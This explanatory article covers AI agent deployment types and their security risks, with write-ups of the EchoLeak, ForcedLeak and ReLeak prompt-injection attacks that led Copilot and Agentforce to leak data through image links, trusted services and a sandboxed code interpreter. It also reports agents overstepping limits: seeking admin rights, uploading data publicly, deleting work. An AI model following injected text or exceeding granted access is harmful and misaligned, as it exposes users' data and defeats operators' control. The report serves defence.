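# Deployment architectures of AI agents: embedded, standalone and multi-agent systems and their security risks

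## What an AI agent is and how it can be turned against its user

An AI agent is a language model running in a software loop that lets it plan a step, act through tools, observe the result and continue until the task is done. A chatbot can explain how to get a refund, while an agent can look up the order, issue the refund and email the customer. Organisations use agents to write code, process documents and answer customers, sometimes for hours without anyone watching each step. The same model may run inside a mail program, on its own on a laptop, or alongside other agents. The security problems vary with the arrangement but share a cause, which is that the model receives its user's instructions and text from strangers through the same channel and cannot reliably tell them apart.

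### The loop and the parts around the model

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the loop as three repeated steps: plan how to make progress, act on the environment with the available tools, and observe the outcome. A system without this loop, such as a single prompt, is not an agent under the report's definition. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides the same cycle into eight stages, some of which simple agents skip: perception, retrieval, reasoning, planning, action selection, execution, observation and reflection. The finer division helps to show which stages attacks target. Across the 274 papers in the survey, most attacks target reasoning and action selection, where the agent turns text into a choice of what to do.

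The model only produces output, usually text. The harness, the software that runs the loop, turns that output into actions and feeds the results back. Some harnesses pause for a person's approval. Tools are the functions an agent can call, such as searching mail, running a command or making a payment. Memory holds information between steps and sometimes between sessions. It can be anything from a conversation log to a database the agent reads and writes over months. Credentials are the keys and tokens that other systems accept as proof that the agent may act. Ideally, they are short-lived and cover a single task.

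OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, warns that a harness provides no isolation by itself. Isolation comes from a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, programs and networks the agent can reach, and from controls in the systems the agent accesses.

### One task, from request to result

Codex CLI is OpenAI's coding agent that runs on a user's own computer. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) traces how it handles a user's request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project to readers.

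Before the model receives the user's request, the harness assembles a prompt. It includes general instructions, descriptions of the tools, an explanation of the sandbox and of when to ask permission, any standing instructions from the user, and the current folder. The request comes last. Each message in the prompt has a role, which indicates how much weight its content should have. From highest to lowest priority, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant.

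The model responds with a tool call, a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the file's contents to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat for many rounds, until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. If the prompt grows too long, the harness replaces it with a summary of what has happened so far.

Outside text enters the prompt when the harness appends the tool's output. If a stranger wrote that README, their words are now in the same prompt as the user's request. The agent's actions take effect when the harness executes a tool call. A coding agent's main product is often the files it changes on the machine, and its closing message only reports the changes. Codex sandboxes only its own command-line tool. Tools that the user connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents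 to tools and data, have to enforce their own limits.

According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), an attacker needs what security engineers call a source and a sink. A source is a way to influence the agent, and a sink is a capability that does damage in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party or following a link. Memory can separate the two in time, since text that enters during one task can affect another much later. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists four attacks that separate research teams published within ten days in July 2026. One used poisoned memory, and another worked against Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent.

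### Why the model has no reliable boundary

SQL injection exploited a similar fault in older software. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and a poorly written program pastes them into its own query and runs them. Parameterised queries fixed this. The program sets the structure of the query first, so the database treats whatever the visitor typed as a value, never as a command.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the fix for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. A database handles instructions and data differently, whereas a language model receives both as one sequence of tokens, or fragments of text, and predicts the next one. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty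 to language itself, because SQL's grammar lets a parser separate code from data and English grammar does not.

Role tags are supposed to fill the gap. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested this in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* by wrapping identical passages of web text in different role tags and training a simple classifier to recover the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening, run through a small open model. Style outweighed the tags, as passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with tags that marked them as the user's. The measure also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Over 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from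 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

There is a mathematical argument for the same limit. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, let $Z$ stand for the model's internal representation of a piece of text. They ask how well anyone could tell from $Z$ alone whether the text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally likely, the lowest achievable error rate is

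$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \mathrm{TV}\left(P_{Z\mid \text{trusted}},\, P_{Z\mid \text{untrusted}}\right)\right)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for two identical distributions to 1 for two that do not overlap at all. The error therefore reaches zero only without any overlap. At the model's input the overlap is certain, because a word like "write" has the same representation in a user's request and in a stranger's email. Deeper in the network, where each representation has absorbed its context, Pant and his co-authors assume the overlap instead of proving it. The experiments by Ye and colleagues make the assumption plausible. The formula does not say how large the overlap is, so it is compatible with attacks that almost never work. It rules out a guarantee.

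The theorem also doesn't cover designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or designs in which a program outside the model authorises each tool call. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) describes two small experimental models of the first kind, with four and seven billion parameters, which receive system instructions and user input as parallel streams. They resisted injection better than single-stream versions trained on the same data, although neither version had security training. The lack of a boundary between trusted and untrusted text is therefore a result of how developers build models today, but because the tested models were small, it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to a leading model.

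Even if instructions were cleanly separated from data, a hard decision would remain, because users sometimes want an agent to follow instructions it finds, such as the to-do list in a colleague's email. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that a policy allowing this has to identify the new instructions in the data and then determine which of them the agent should obey.

Not every attack works. In July 2026 the testing firm Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against coding agents with browser tools. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that no attempt succeeded against three Claude models with Anthropic's automatic action check on, and that an average of 0.09% succeeded with it off. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it reports success rates of 5.83% with OpenAI's equivalent check and 19.03% without.

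The figures for the Claude models are low, but the attacks were tuned against an older Claude model and then fixed in advance, whereas a determined attacker adjusts to the target. Ye and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which adaptive attackers came close to 100% success against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection may contain many versions of the same attack.

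### Prompt injection, the confused deputy and least privilege

Prompt injection uses text to make a model depart from the instructions it is meant to follow. In direct injection, the attacker types that text to the agent. In indirect injection, the attacker plants it in something the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output, and the agent follows it as if it came from the user. David C gives the example of a recruiter whose system scores CVs with a language model. A candidate can attack the system without having access to it, by hiding a line in the CV that instructs the model to approve the application.

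The term "prompt injection" is used in different ways. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses it only for attacks by a third party, neither the user nor the AI. This limits it to the indirect kind, which turns an agent against its own user. OpenAI's security engineers found that the attacks that work best in practice are no longer crude hidden commands. They increasingly resemble the social engineering that fraudsters use on employees, such as a plausible message about plausible business. Filtering out such messages is much like detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

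An agent turned against its user is a confused deputy, an older computer security term for a program with high privileges that someone without those privileges induces to use them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, describes a hypothetical procurement agent. To avoid friction, its owners give it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and, through the agent, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action.

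Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable" and concludes that designers should limit the damage its confusion can do. The oldest rule for this is least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task needs. The attacker would have gained far less from a procurement agent that could read contracts and propose payments but not approve them. He also passes on a stricter version, from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes information from some party drops to that party's privileges. An agent reading mail from strangers would then have no privileged tools. The rule is sound, but it would remove much of the appeal of a mail agent, which is that it can act on what strangers send.

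### Three sources of harm

Malicious users can misdirect an agent too, not just outside attackers, and they can do it simply by asking. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical update agent with permission to write anywhere on a company's devices. An insider asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, even though the insider is not in the IT group allowed to touch those logs. Checking the insider's own permissions would have helped here, but screening web pages and emails for hidden instructions would not.

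The remaining source of harm needs no adversary. OpenAI's enterprise guide describes an invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoices keep moving. The vendor and the amount may both be within its limits, but signing a new contract was never part of the task. Anthropic has published real cases from inside the company, all of which its automatic check stopped. After an upload to an internal drive failed, an agent tried to put the same report on a public code-sharing site. Another, asked to set up read-only access to billing, tried to get a role with full administrative control. A third tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which cluster software runs programs, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors.

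Outside the laboratory, the outcome can be worse. An agent reportedly deleted the whole final cut of a Swedish reality show's upcoming season (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The underlying weaknesses are familiar. Reid and colleagues list fabricated answers, losing track of long tasks, sensitivity to small changes in wording and misstated confidence.

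Willison, who named prompt injection in 2022, treats accidental damage and injection as separate safety problems and worries more about injection. That ranking makes sense because accidental damage is random, whereas an attacker looks for the most valuable thing the agent can reach and keeps trying.

Official categories sometimes divide the risks differently. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, groups them by what has happened to the model: attacks through data, deliberately planted backdoors, and harmful behaviour by uncompromised models. A backdoor is an outside attack carried out before deployment. The insider with the firewall logs does not clearly fit any of the three groups.

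### Reach, blast radius and maximum completed effect

Whatever the source of the harm, its size depends on what the agent can do, which OpenAI's guide describes with three measures. An agent's reach is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can send things to. Its effective blast radius is the harm still possible after all enforced controls are taken into account. A mail server that blocks the agent's emails to customers reduces this radius, but a prompt asking the agent not to send them does not, because nothing enforces it. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can bring about before an independent person or system has to make another decision.

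The guide applies these to an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Its reach is broad because it can read sensitive records and prepare messages to people outside the company. If the company requires a person to approve every message before it goes out, the maximum completed effect on that path falls to a draft, because the agent can no longer send a reply by itself. But the agent has already read the records by the time anyone sees the draft, and the same information could still leave by any other permitted path. The company therefore also has to limit the data the agent can read and every other path out.

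That calculation does not depend on the model. If the company switched to a more careful one, the agent could still reach the same records, data could still leave by the same routes, and approval would still happen at the same point. Moving the same model from a mail program to a laptop, or connecting it to other agents, can change all of these. Deployment types can therefore be compared by who supplies the harness and the tools, whose credentials the agent carries, what its memory keeps, where outside text gets in, and what controls apply between a tool call and its effect.

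## How agents are classified by where they run and what they connect to

There is no single standard classification of AI agents. Researchers and vendors sort them by user interface, by who runs the software, by the number of agents, or by how often a person must approve their actions. Most security differences between deployments depend on where the harness runs, who operates it, whose credentials the agent uses, what untrusted content it reads, and which other agents it can affect. The terms embedded, standalone and multi-agent are shorthand for common combinations of these factors. The first two describe where an agent runs and "multi-agent" describes what it connects to, so an embedded agent can also belong to a multi-agent system.

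### Five questions about a deployment

Where the harness runs affects which files and networks the agent can reach and who can isolate it. OpenAI's enterprise guide distinguishes local harnesses, which run on a device or server that the deploying company controls, from remote ones, which run outside the user's device. In a hybrid deployment, a remote harness works through tools or connectors that stay inside the company's infrastructure. A local harness may still send prompts and tool results to a model on the provider's servers, so data does not necessarily stay local.

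Under the guide's definitions, a harness on the company's own server is both local, because the company controls the server, and remote, because the server is not the user's device. The classification therefore has to record who operates an agent separately from where it runs. A company that operates its own agent manages the runtime, the credentials and the access controls, and the provider supplies only the model. If the provider operates the platform, it has to secure the service and keep each customer's data separate. The company still decides who may use the agent, what data it may access and when a person must approve an action. The company is also responsible for any connector it runs, even when a remote agent calls it.

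An agent can use its user's login, a service account or an identity of its own. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) examines Amazon Bedrock Agents, a cloud platform on which agents act under a role that belongs to the service. Amazon's logs can attribute every call to that role, but the role does not identify the person who asked for the work. If a junior clerk and a finance director use the same agent, the tools receive the same credential for both.

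The untrusted content an agent reads depends largely on its job. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey that sorts agents by occupation, contrasts coding agents with web agents. Coding agents have broad rights to read and change files, so a bad plan can damage a project directly. Web agents mostly read pages written by strangers.

Agents can affect one another without exchanging messages. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which a compromised agent writes false information into a shared memory, and agents that never encountered the attacker then act on it. Two agents that a company bought separately can therefore form a multi-agent system just by reading and updating the same customer database.

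### Embedded, standalone and multi-agent

An embedded agent, such as an assistant that drafts replies in a mail program, runs inside a host application that supplies its data, its permissions and most of its controls. The application's vendor usually provides the harness, and the agent often has the same rights in the application as its user. A standalone agent has its own runtime outside any host application, on a laptop, in a browser or on a server. Codex CLI, which runs commands on the user's own computer, is an example. No host supplies a standalone agent's permissions, so its operator decides which logins, tools and files it gets.

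Embedded and standalone agents can both belong to a multi-agent system, which consists of two or more agents that can affect what the others know or do. An office suite may split a request among several agents that all run inside it, and a coding agent on a laptop may start other agents to search different parts of a project. An agent's type doesn't depend on whether it reads untrusted content. For example, an embedded mail assistant regularly reads messages from strangers, while a standalone agent that sorts the files in one folder may never read untrusted content.

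Browser agents are a borderline case. The browser is a sort of host application, but it does not control the data on the websites the agent visits or what a logged-in user may do there. An agent with access to the user's open sessions can move from webmail to an online bank. That makes it more like an agent on a laptop than a feature of a mail program, so it counts as standalone.

OpenClaw, a personal assistant that runs mainly on the user's machine, is harder to classify. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes it, based on OpenClaw's public materials, as always open to incoming messages, connected to tools and active in a wider community of agents. It is standalone in terms of where it runs, but contact with other agents can make it part of a multi-agent system that its user did not set up.

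*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) describes an "embedded profile" in which the software that controls an agent shares an application process or machine with the software that runs it. This arrangement is fast and simple, but a single defect in the application can affect both. For high-risk uses, the audit log and policy checks may have to run elsewhere.

Engineers also use "embedded" for computers built into devices such as sensors and motor controllers. *Toward a Modular Architecture for Embedded Agent Systems at the Edge* (Rüb and Gerhards, 2026) proposes two designs for agents on such hardware. In the first, a gateway device with more than about 512 megabytes of memory runs a small language model itself. In the second, a microcontroller with less than 512 kilobytes sends its readings to an agent in the cloud and runs only simple functions, such as safety rules, on the device. Although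 the gateway agent is called embedded, it has no host application, so it is standalone in the software sense.

### Published schemes

Most published schemes answer one or two of the five questions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 products, sorts agents by their main interface. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) sorts systems by how many agents they contain and whether they are closed (under unified control) or open to agents from other developers. Shahriar and colleagues treat the number of agents and their autonomy as separate scales. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for software that checks an agent's actions before they take effect, starts from what the customer controls.

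| Scheme | Basis | Classes | Questions it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staufer and colleagues | Main interface | 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents, 13 enterprise workflow agents | Untrusted content, in part |
| OpenAI | Operator and harness location | Enterprise-managed or platform-managed; local, remote or hybrid | Location and operator |
| Wibowo and Polyzos | Number of agents and openness | Single agent, closed multi-agent, open multi-agent | Other agents |
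| Shahriar and colleagues | Number of agents; human approval | Single, multi-agent or hybrid; autonomy levels 0 to 3 | Other agents |
| Baek and colleagues | Coordination among agents, as one of four dimensions | Single, hierarchical, pipeline, collaborative, dynamic | Other agents |
| *AARM* | What the customer controls | Network, code, host, or policy only | Location and operator |
| *Securing Computer-Use Agents* | Setting of use | Research agent, consumer assistant, self-hosted gateway | Operator, in part |

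None of these schemes classifies agents by whose credentials they use, although OpenAI's guide assigns responsibility for protecting those credentials. The omission is a weakness because credentials determine what a hijacked agent can do.

The schemes differ partly because they serve different purposes. A survey that relies on public information can classify products by their interface, which anyone can see, while a security team needs to know who runs the harness. Surveys of attacks differ even more. Wibowo and Polyzos compare theirs with five others and list a different organising principle for each, such as the source of the threat or the stage of the system's life. Only one of the five fully covers open multi-agent systems. Among official schemes, NIST separates single-agent from multi-agent use cases, while the EU's AI Act bases its risk classes mainly on what a system is for.

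### What the AI Agent Index found

The 2025 AI Agent Index describes the market as of 31 December 2025. Staufer and colleagues used language models with web search to find 95 candidates and kept 30. To qualify, an agent had to manage at least three tool calls on its own, have write access to a computer, and handle loosely specified tasks. It also had to be a general-purpose product that the public could use without programming. The product or its developer had to be prominent, for example through 10,000 web searches or a valuation of at least a billion dollars.

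Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields for each product, using only public information and without testing the agents, and a second person reviewed every entry. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but the developers of only four of the 30 products sent substantive comments.

Eight of the 45 fields in the AI Agent Index concern safety, giving 240 safety entries across the 30 products. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these entries. Information was missing for 66% of the safety entries on enterprise workflow agents, 60% on browser agents and 44% on chat applications. Four products had published safety evaluations of the agent itself, not just the underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The index's *Further Details* page counts 13 products with frontier levels of autonomy, so nine of those had no published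 evaluation of this kind.

Evaluating the model alone cannot show how an agent behaves with a particular set of tools, memory and permissions. Most of the companies in the Index build on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose safety reports may not cover those additions. For example, HubSpot builds its Breeze agents on OpenAI's models and supplies the orchestration. Customers then configure the agents without being able to inspect the model, and HubSpot cannot foresee every way they will use it.

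An empty field means that the researchers found nothing public, though the company may have done testing it didn't publish. Enterprise vendors in particular tend to publish compliance certificates instead of test results. The entries are also nearly a year old and predate the Trajectory Labs tests of coding agents in July 2026. Even so, a buyer who relied on public documents at the end of 2025 would have had little basis for comparing most of these products.

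The Index is less useful for comparing architectures. Its chat category contains both Claude Code, which works through a terminal, and ChatGPT Agent, which works in a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts. The two can access different files, and different parties are responsible for isolating them. The selection rules also exclude single-purpose tools and companies' internal agents, so the Index omits many assistants built into specialised software.

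### One invoice assistant, deployed three ways

Suppose a company wants an assistant to read suppliers' invoices, match them to purchase orders and prepare payments. It could switch on a feature of its accounting suite, let a clerk run an agent on a laptop, or have its IT department build a group of agents, and all three could use the same model.

| Question | Feature of the accounting suite | Agent on the clerk's laptop | Group of agents |
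|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the harness run? | On the suite vendor's servers | On the laptop | On the company's server |
| Who operates it? | The vendor; the company chooses the settings | The clerk, within the IT department's limits | The IT department |
| Whose credentials does it use? | The clerk's, for the suite only | The clerk's, for email, files, the suite and the bank | A separate account for each agent |
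| What untrusted content does it read? | Invoices and suppliers' messages in the suite | Invoices, and any email, file or web page it opens | Invoices, through an intake agent whose output the others read |
| Which other agents can it affect? | Any others that use the suite's records | Any that read the files it changes | A matching agent, and through it a payment agent |

Suppose a fraudster sends an invoice with a hidden instruction to replace a supplier's bank details. If the suite's agent follows the instruction, it can change the supplier's record only when the clerk's role allows it. If the suite holds such changes until another employee confirms them, that employee can reject the change before it takes effect. The company cannot add this setting itself if the vendor's software lacks it.

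The laptop agent could follow the same instruction in the accounting suite, and it could also reach the clerk's email and the bank's website. It would access each of those services through the clerk's valid login. But the company can protect the laptop without waiting for a vendor, by putting the agent in a sandbox, blocking network destinations or taking away the bank login.

In the group, the intake agent that reads the invoice isn't authorized to pay anyone, but it can still pass on the false account number. If the payment agent accepts anything sent from inside the company, the money goes to the fraudster. Because the company built the links between the agents, it can insert an ordinary program that compares each account number with the supplier's record on file and blocks any that differ.

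The laptop agent looks the most dangerous here mainly because the example gives it the most access. If it had access to only one folder of invoices and no logins, it would be safer than a suite feature that can release payments.

### Do permissions matter more than architecture?

One objection to this classification is that an agent's permissions and autonomy may predict its risk better than its type. Shahriar and colleagues' autonomy scale supports this objection. It runs from level 0, where the agent only makes recommendations, to level 3, where it plans and acts with little or no human involvement. They point out that a level 1 copilot and a level 3 agent may run on the same model and differ only in whether a person approves an action before it happens.

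Autonomy also varies within a type of agent, and even within a product. Staufer and colleagues use a five-level scale, where the user directs everything at level 1 and only observes at level 5. On this scale, ordinary chat is at level 1, while a "deep research" mode in the same product can be anywhere from 3 to 5. Enterprise workflow agents are at level 1 or 2 while employees design them, but often at levels 3 to 5 once they are running. According to Baek and colleagues, two multi-agent systems with similar communication structures can differ substantially in security, depending on how they handle identity, authority and shared information.

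The label "embedded" adds little to a risk estimate for one deployment at one moment if the assessor already knows exactly what the agent can read, change and send, and where a person has to approve. But the architecture determines who can set those permissions, which software can enforce them, and what that software can monitor.

*AARM* shows that where a company can check an agent's tool calls depends on which parts of the deployment it controls. A company that hosts its own agent can check them on the network, inside the agent's code or in the operating system. If it controls only the network, it can route tool calls through a gateway, but the gateway will miss shell commands and changes to local files. If a vendor runs the agent, the company controls none of these places. It can still write a policy, but the policy takes effect only if the vendor provides a point at which to apply it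 and waits for the policy decision before acting.

Surapani and colleagues work through a case that shows why the place of the check matters. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to email the user's salary details to an outside address. The user has not authorised the assistant to send any email. They then consider four places for a check:

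- A guard next to the model sees the proposed email, but it doesn't know that the request came from the invitation unless another component supplies that information. A helper agent that reaches the email tool by another route bypasses the guard.
- A wrapper around the email tool can limit messages to internal addresses, but it cannot distinguish this message from an outside email that the user did ask for.
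- A gateway at the email service sees a valid credential and an outside address. Without a record of who delegated what, it must either block all outside email or let this message through.
- A guard in the orchestrator, with a record of where each piece of text came from, can refuse the email for the right reason. It cannot stop a call that goes around the orchestrator, so the email service needs a check of its own as well.

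The user, the task, the attack and the user's limit on the assistant are the same in every version, but only some of the checks have enough information to apply that limit.

Permissions narrow enough for a single task may not be available. On Bedrock, when one agent calls another, the second acts under the role's existing permissions instead of a narrower set for the user's task. Nothing passed between the two agents limits the second to, for example, one invoice from one supplier on one day. Surapani and colleagues rate three set-ups against seven requirements, including attributing each action to a person and narrowing authority as it passes from agent to agent. Bedrock substantially meets four of the seven. A workflow between two organisations with no shared identity system meets none, although that set-up is hypothetical and they found no documented implementation.

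Common standards could make the architecture matter less by giving customers the same controls in every architecture. According to the same review, no standard or combination of standards covered all of identity, delegation, enforcement and audit as of August 2026.

These arguments come from analysing designs, not from experiments. A direct test would give the same model the same task and permissions in several architectures, then attack each one. The existing evidence is poorly suited to that comparison. Baek and colleagues examined 22 studies that attacked agents and published their materials. They found that most concerned single agents and that the measures of success varied too much to compare easily. It is therefore uncertain how much the architecture changes the success rate of attacks. It is much clearer who can install a check, because that follows from who runs the software.

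A company can sometimes recover part of that control. If a vendor offers no way to apply a policy, *AARM* recommends adding checks to the tools and data services that the company exposes to the agent. In the invoice example, the company's payment system could reject unfamiliar account numbers, whatever the agent requests. The company would still depend on the vendor to control what the agent does inside the accounting suite.

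## Agents built into other software

An embedded agent works with its host application's data and permissions, so a company that already uses an office suite can add an assistant without creating new accounts or moving files. This access is risky because outsiders write some of the application's records by sending emails, filling in web forms or opening support tickets. An agent that reads these records along with those written by employees can leak private information to an outsider, even if employees do nothing unusual.

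### From a question to an answer inside the host

An employee might ask Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office suite, what is delaying a project. The underlying model was not trained on the company's files, so the host software has to find the relevant ones and copy them into the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) reports that Copilot searches Microsoft Graph, a service that covers the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and chat history.

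Search systems of this kind commonly turn each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They turn the question into a vector too and score each passage by how closely the two point in the same direction:

$$\text{similarity}(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

$q$ is the vector for the question and $d$ the vector for the passage. A score near 1 means that the question and passage are about the same thing. Microsoft does not publish the details of Copilot's search, which may work differently. The formula does not depend on who wrote the passage, so unless the host adds a rule about authors, a stranger's email about the project can outrank a colleague's report on it.

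According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Copilot can read only the emails and files that its user has permission to read, and outsiders cannot query it. These permissions stop one employee from using Copilot to open another's private mail. They do not separate the company's documents from messages sent by strangers, because the employee is allowed to read both.

The model then receives a single prompt with the employee's question, the earlier conversation, the retrieved passages, and details such as the names of the user and the company. If one of those passages contains a prompt injection, the injection is in the same prompt as the private records.

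In 2025 Copilot could not send an email by itself, and its answer went only to the employee's screen, but information could still leave through that answer. The application displays the answer as a formatted page, which can contain links and images. To show an image, the browser requests it from a web address, and the address can itself contain data. Whoever runs the server at that address can read the data. Anything that makes a computer contact the outside world is therefore an output channel, even if its designers did not intend it to carry messages.

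An agent in a customer database works in much the same way, but it retrieves contacts, sales records and past correspondence. It may also act through a service account, which gives it the same access whoever is asking. A service desk agent has an even more direct output channel, because it reads a customer's ticket, looks up related cases and drafts a reply to the person who wrote the ticket. If it can send that reply without approval, an attacker who submits a ticket may not need a hidden channel to get data out.

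### EchoLeak

In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research team of the security firm Aim Security, reported to Microsoft that a single email could make Copilot send private data to an outsider. The flaw, which the team named EchoLeak, is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. Researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. The victim did, however, have to ask Copilot something that led its search to retrieve the email. This requirement gave little protection. Ravia, who led the research, found that one email covering many subjects came up for a range of questions.

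Several safeguards stood between that email and the attacker's server, and each one failed:

- A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injections. It missed this email because the instructions were phrased as a request to the human recipient and never mentioned AI.
- A filter removed external links and images from Copilot's answers, but it recognised only some of the ways to write them.
- The browser loaded images only from approved domains. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched outside addresses on request, so the approved service could pass data on to an unapproved server.
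- Copilot normally names the sources of its answers, but the email could persuade it to leave this one out. The victim would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image.

None of these safeguards addressed the central step, in which a stranger's email directed the model to the most sensitive material in the prompt. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", and it is a case of the confused deputy problem. The permission system worked as designed, since Copilot read only what the victim was entitled to read, but nothing kept an outsider's text from controlling what happened to those records.

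Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. It published its advisory on 11 June, the day Aim Labs disclosed the research. Reddy and Gujral describe changes that strip the overlooked kinds of link and image from incoming external content. They also mention reports of new options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts.

EchoLeak was a demonstrated weakness with no known victims. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers. Reddy and Gujral report a more cautious statement, that Microsoft had no evidence of anyone exploiting it. Microsoft was better placed than its customers to look for traces because it ran the service that would have relayed the stolen data.

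Its severity is also open to interpretation. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists two scores out of 10, 9.3 (critical) and 7.5 (high). The lower score is based on a high loss of confidentiality and no effect on the integrity or availability of data, meaning that an attacker could have read the company's records but not changed or deleted them.

Reddy and Gujral propose marking external text with tags and instructing the model not to obey anything inside them. Experiments by Ye and colleagues, in which writing style outweighed role tags, suggest this would help less than it appears to. A stronger measure is to exclude outside messages from any prompt that contains internal documents. Copilot could not then do some useful work, such as checking a customer's complaint against the contract, and Reddy and Gujral acknowledge that such restrictions reduce what the assistant can do.

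Copilot had a similar flaw before EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) reports that a researcher discovered it in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed it that July. A phishing email made Copilot retrieve sensitive information from the user's inbox and hide it in a link as invisible characters. The attacker received the data only if the user clicked the link, whereas EchoLeak required no click.

### ForcedLeak and the public web form

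Agentforce, a platform for building agents around Salesforce's customer database, had a comparable flaw called ForcedLeak, which the security firm Noma reported on 28 July 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025). It affected customers who used Web-to-Lead, a feature that puts a form on a company's website and saves what visitors enter as sales leads. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, Noma showed that an attacker could enter instructions in the form, which the database stored as customer data. An agent that later processed the lead could follow these instructions and disclose other customers' records.

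An attacker didn't need an employee's email address, because the company's public form let anyone add entries to its database. A sales team can't realistically close such a form, so the practical defence is to restrict what the agent can do after reading the entries.

Salesforce blocked its agents from sending output to addresses outside a trusted list. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that by 8 September Salesforce had made this change and regained control of an expired domain that attackers could have exploited. Anyone can register an expired domain, so a list of trusted addresses can become unsafe without being edited. Hackread also passes on advice that customers should search their existing leads for unusual submissions. Blocking the output does not delete instructions that an attacker has already planted, and another agent might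 read them months later.

### ReLeak

The most important case of 2026 is a second round of attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, because it tested a product that Microsoft had already repaired. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three new zero-click attacks on 3 December. Simonovich works in the research team behind the first round, which was renamed Cato AI Labs after Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025.

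Each attack began with an email that the victim never opened and that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary work question. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes how the data got out:

- Copilot put confidential information into the address of an image. Microsoft's Bing service then fetched the image and passed the information to the attacker's server.
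- Copilot saved an Office or PDF file with a link that contained the data. The data left when Microsoft's background software processed the file.
- Copilot's code interpreter, which runs programs in a sandbox meant to have no network access, sent the data directly. The researchers had found a way around the restriction, and Microsoft rated this flaw critical, with a score of 8.6.

The Bing route closely resembles EchoLeak but used a different trusted Microsoft service. The other two routes used features that write files and run code. Faisal links the new routes to Copilot's growing abilities, each of which added another way to get data out.

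Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft fixed the code interpreter on 17 September, the saved files on 11 November and the Bing route on 15 November, again on its own servers. The Bing route remained open for at least 87 days after Cato reported it. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) gives the same range of dates and reports that Cato knows of no exploitation. This is weaker evidence than the confirmation Ravia attributes to Microsoft for EchoLeak, because Cato can report only what it has seen.

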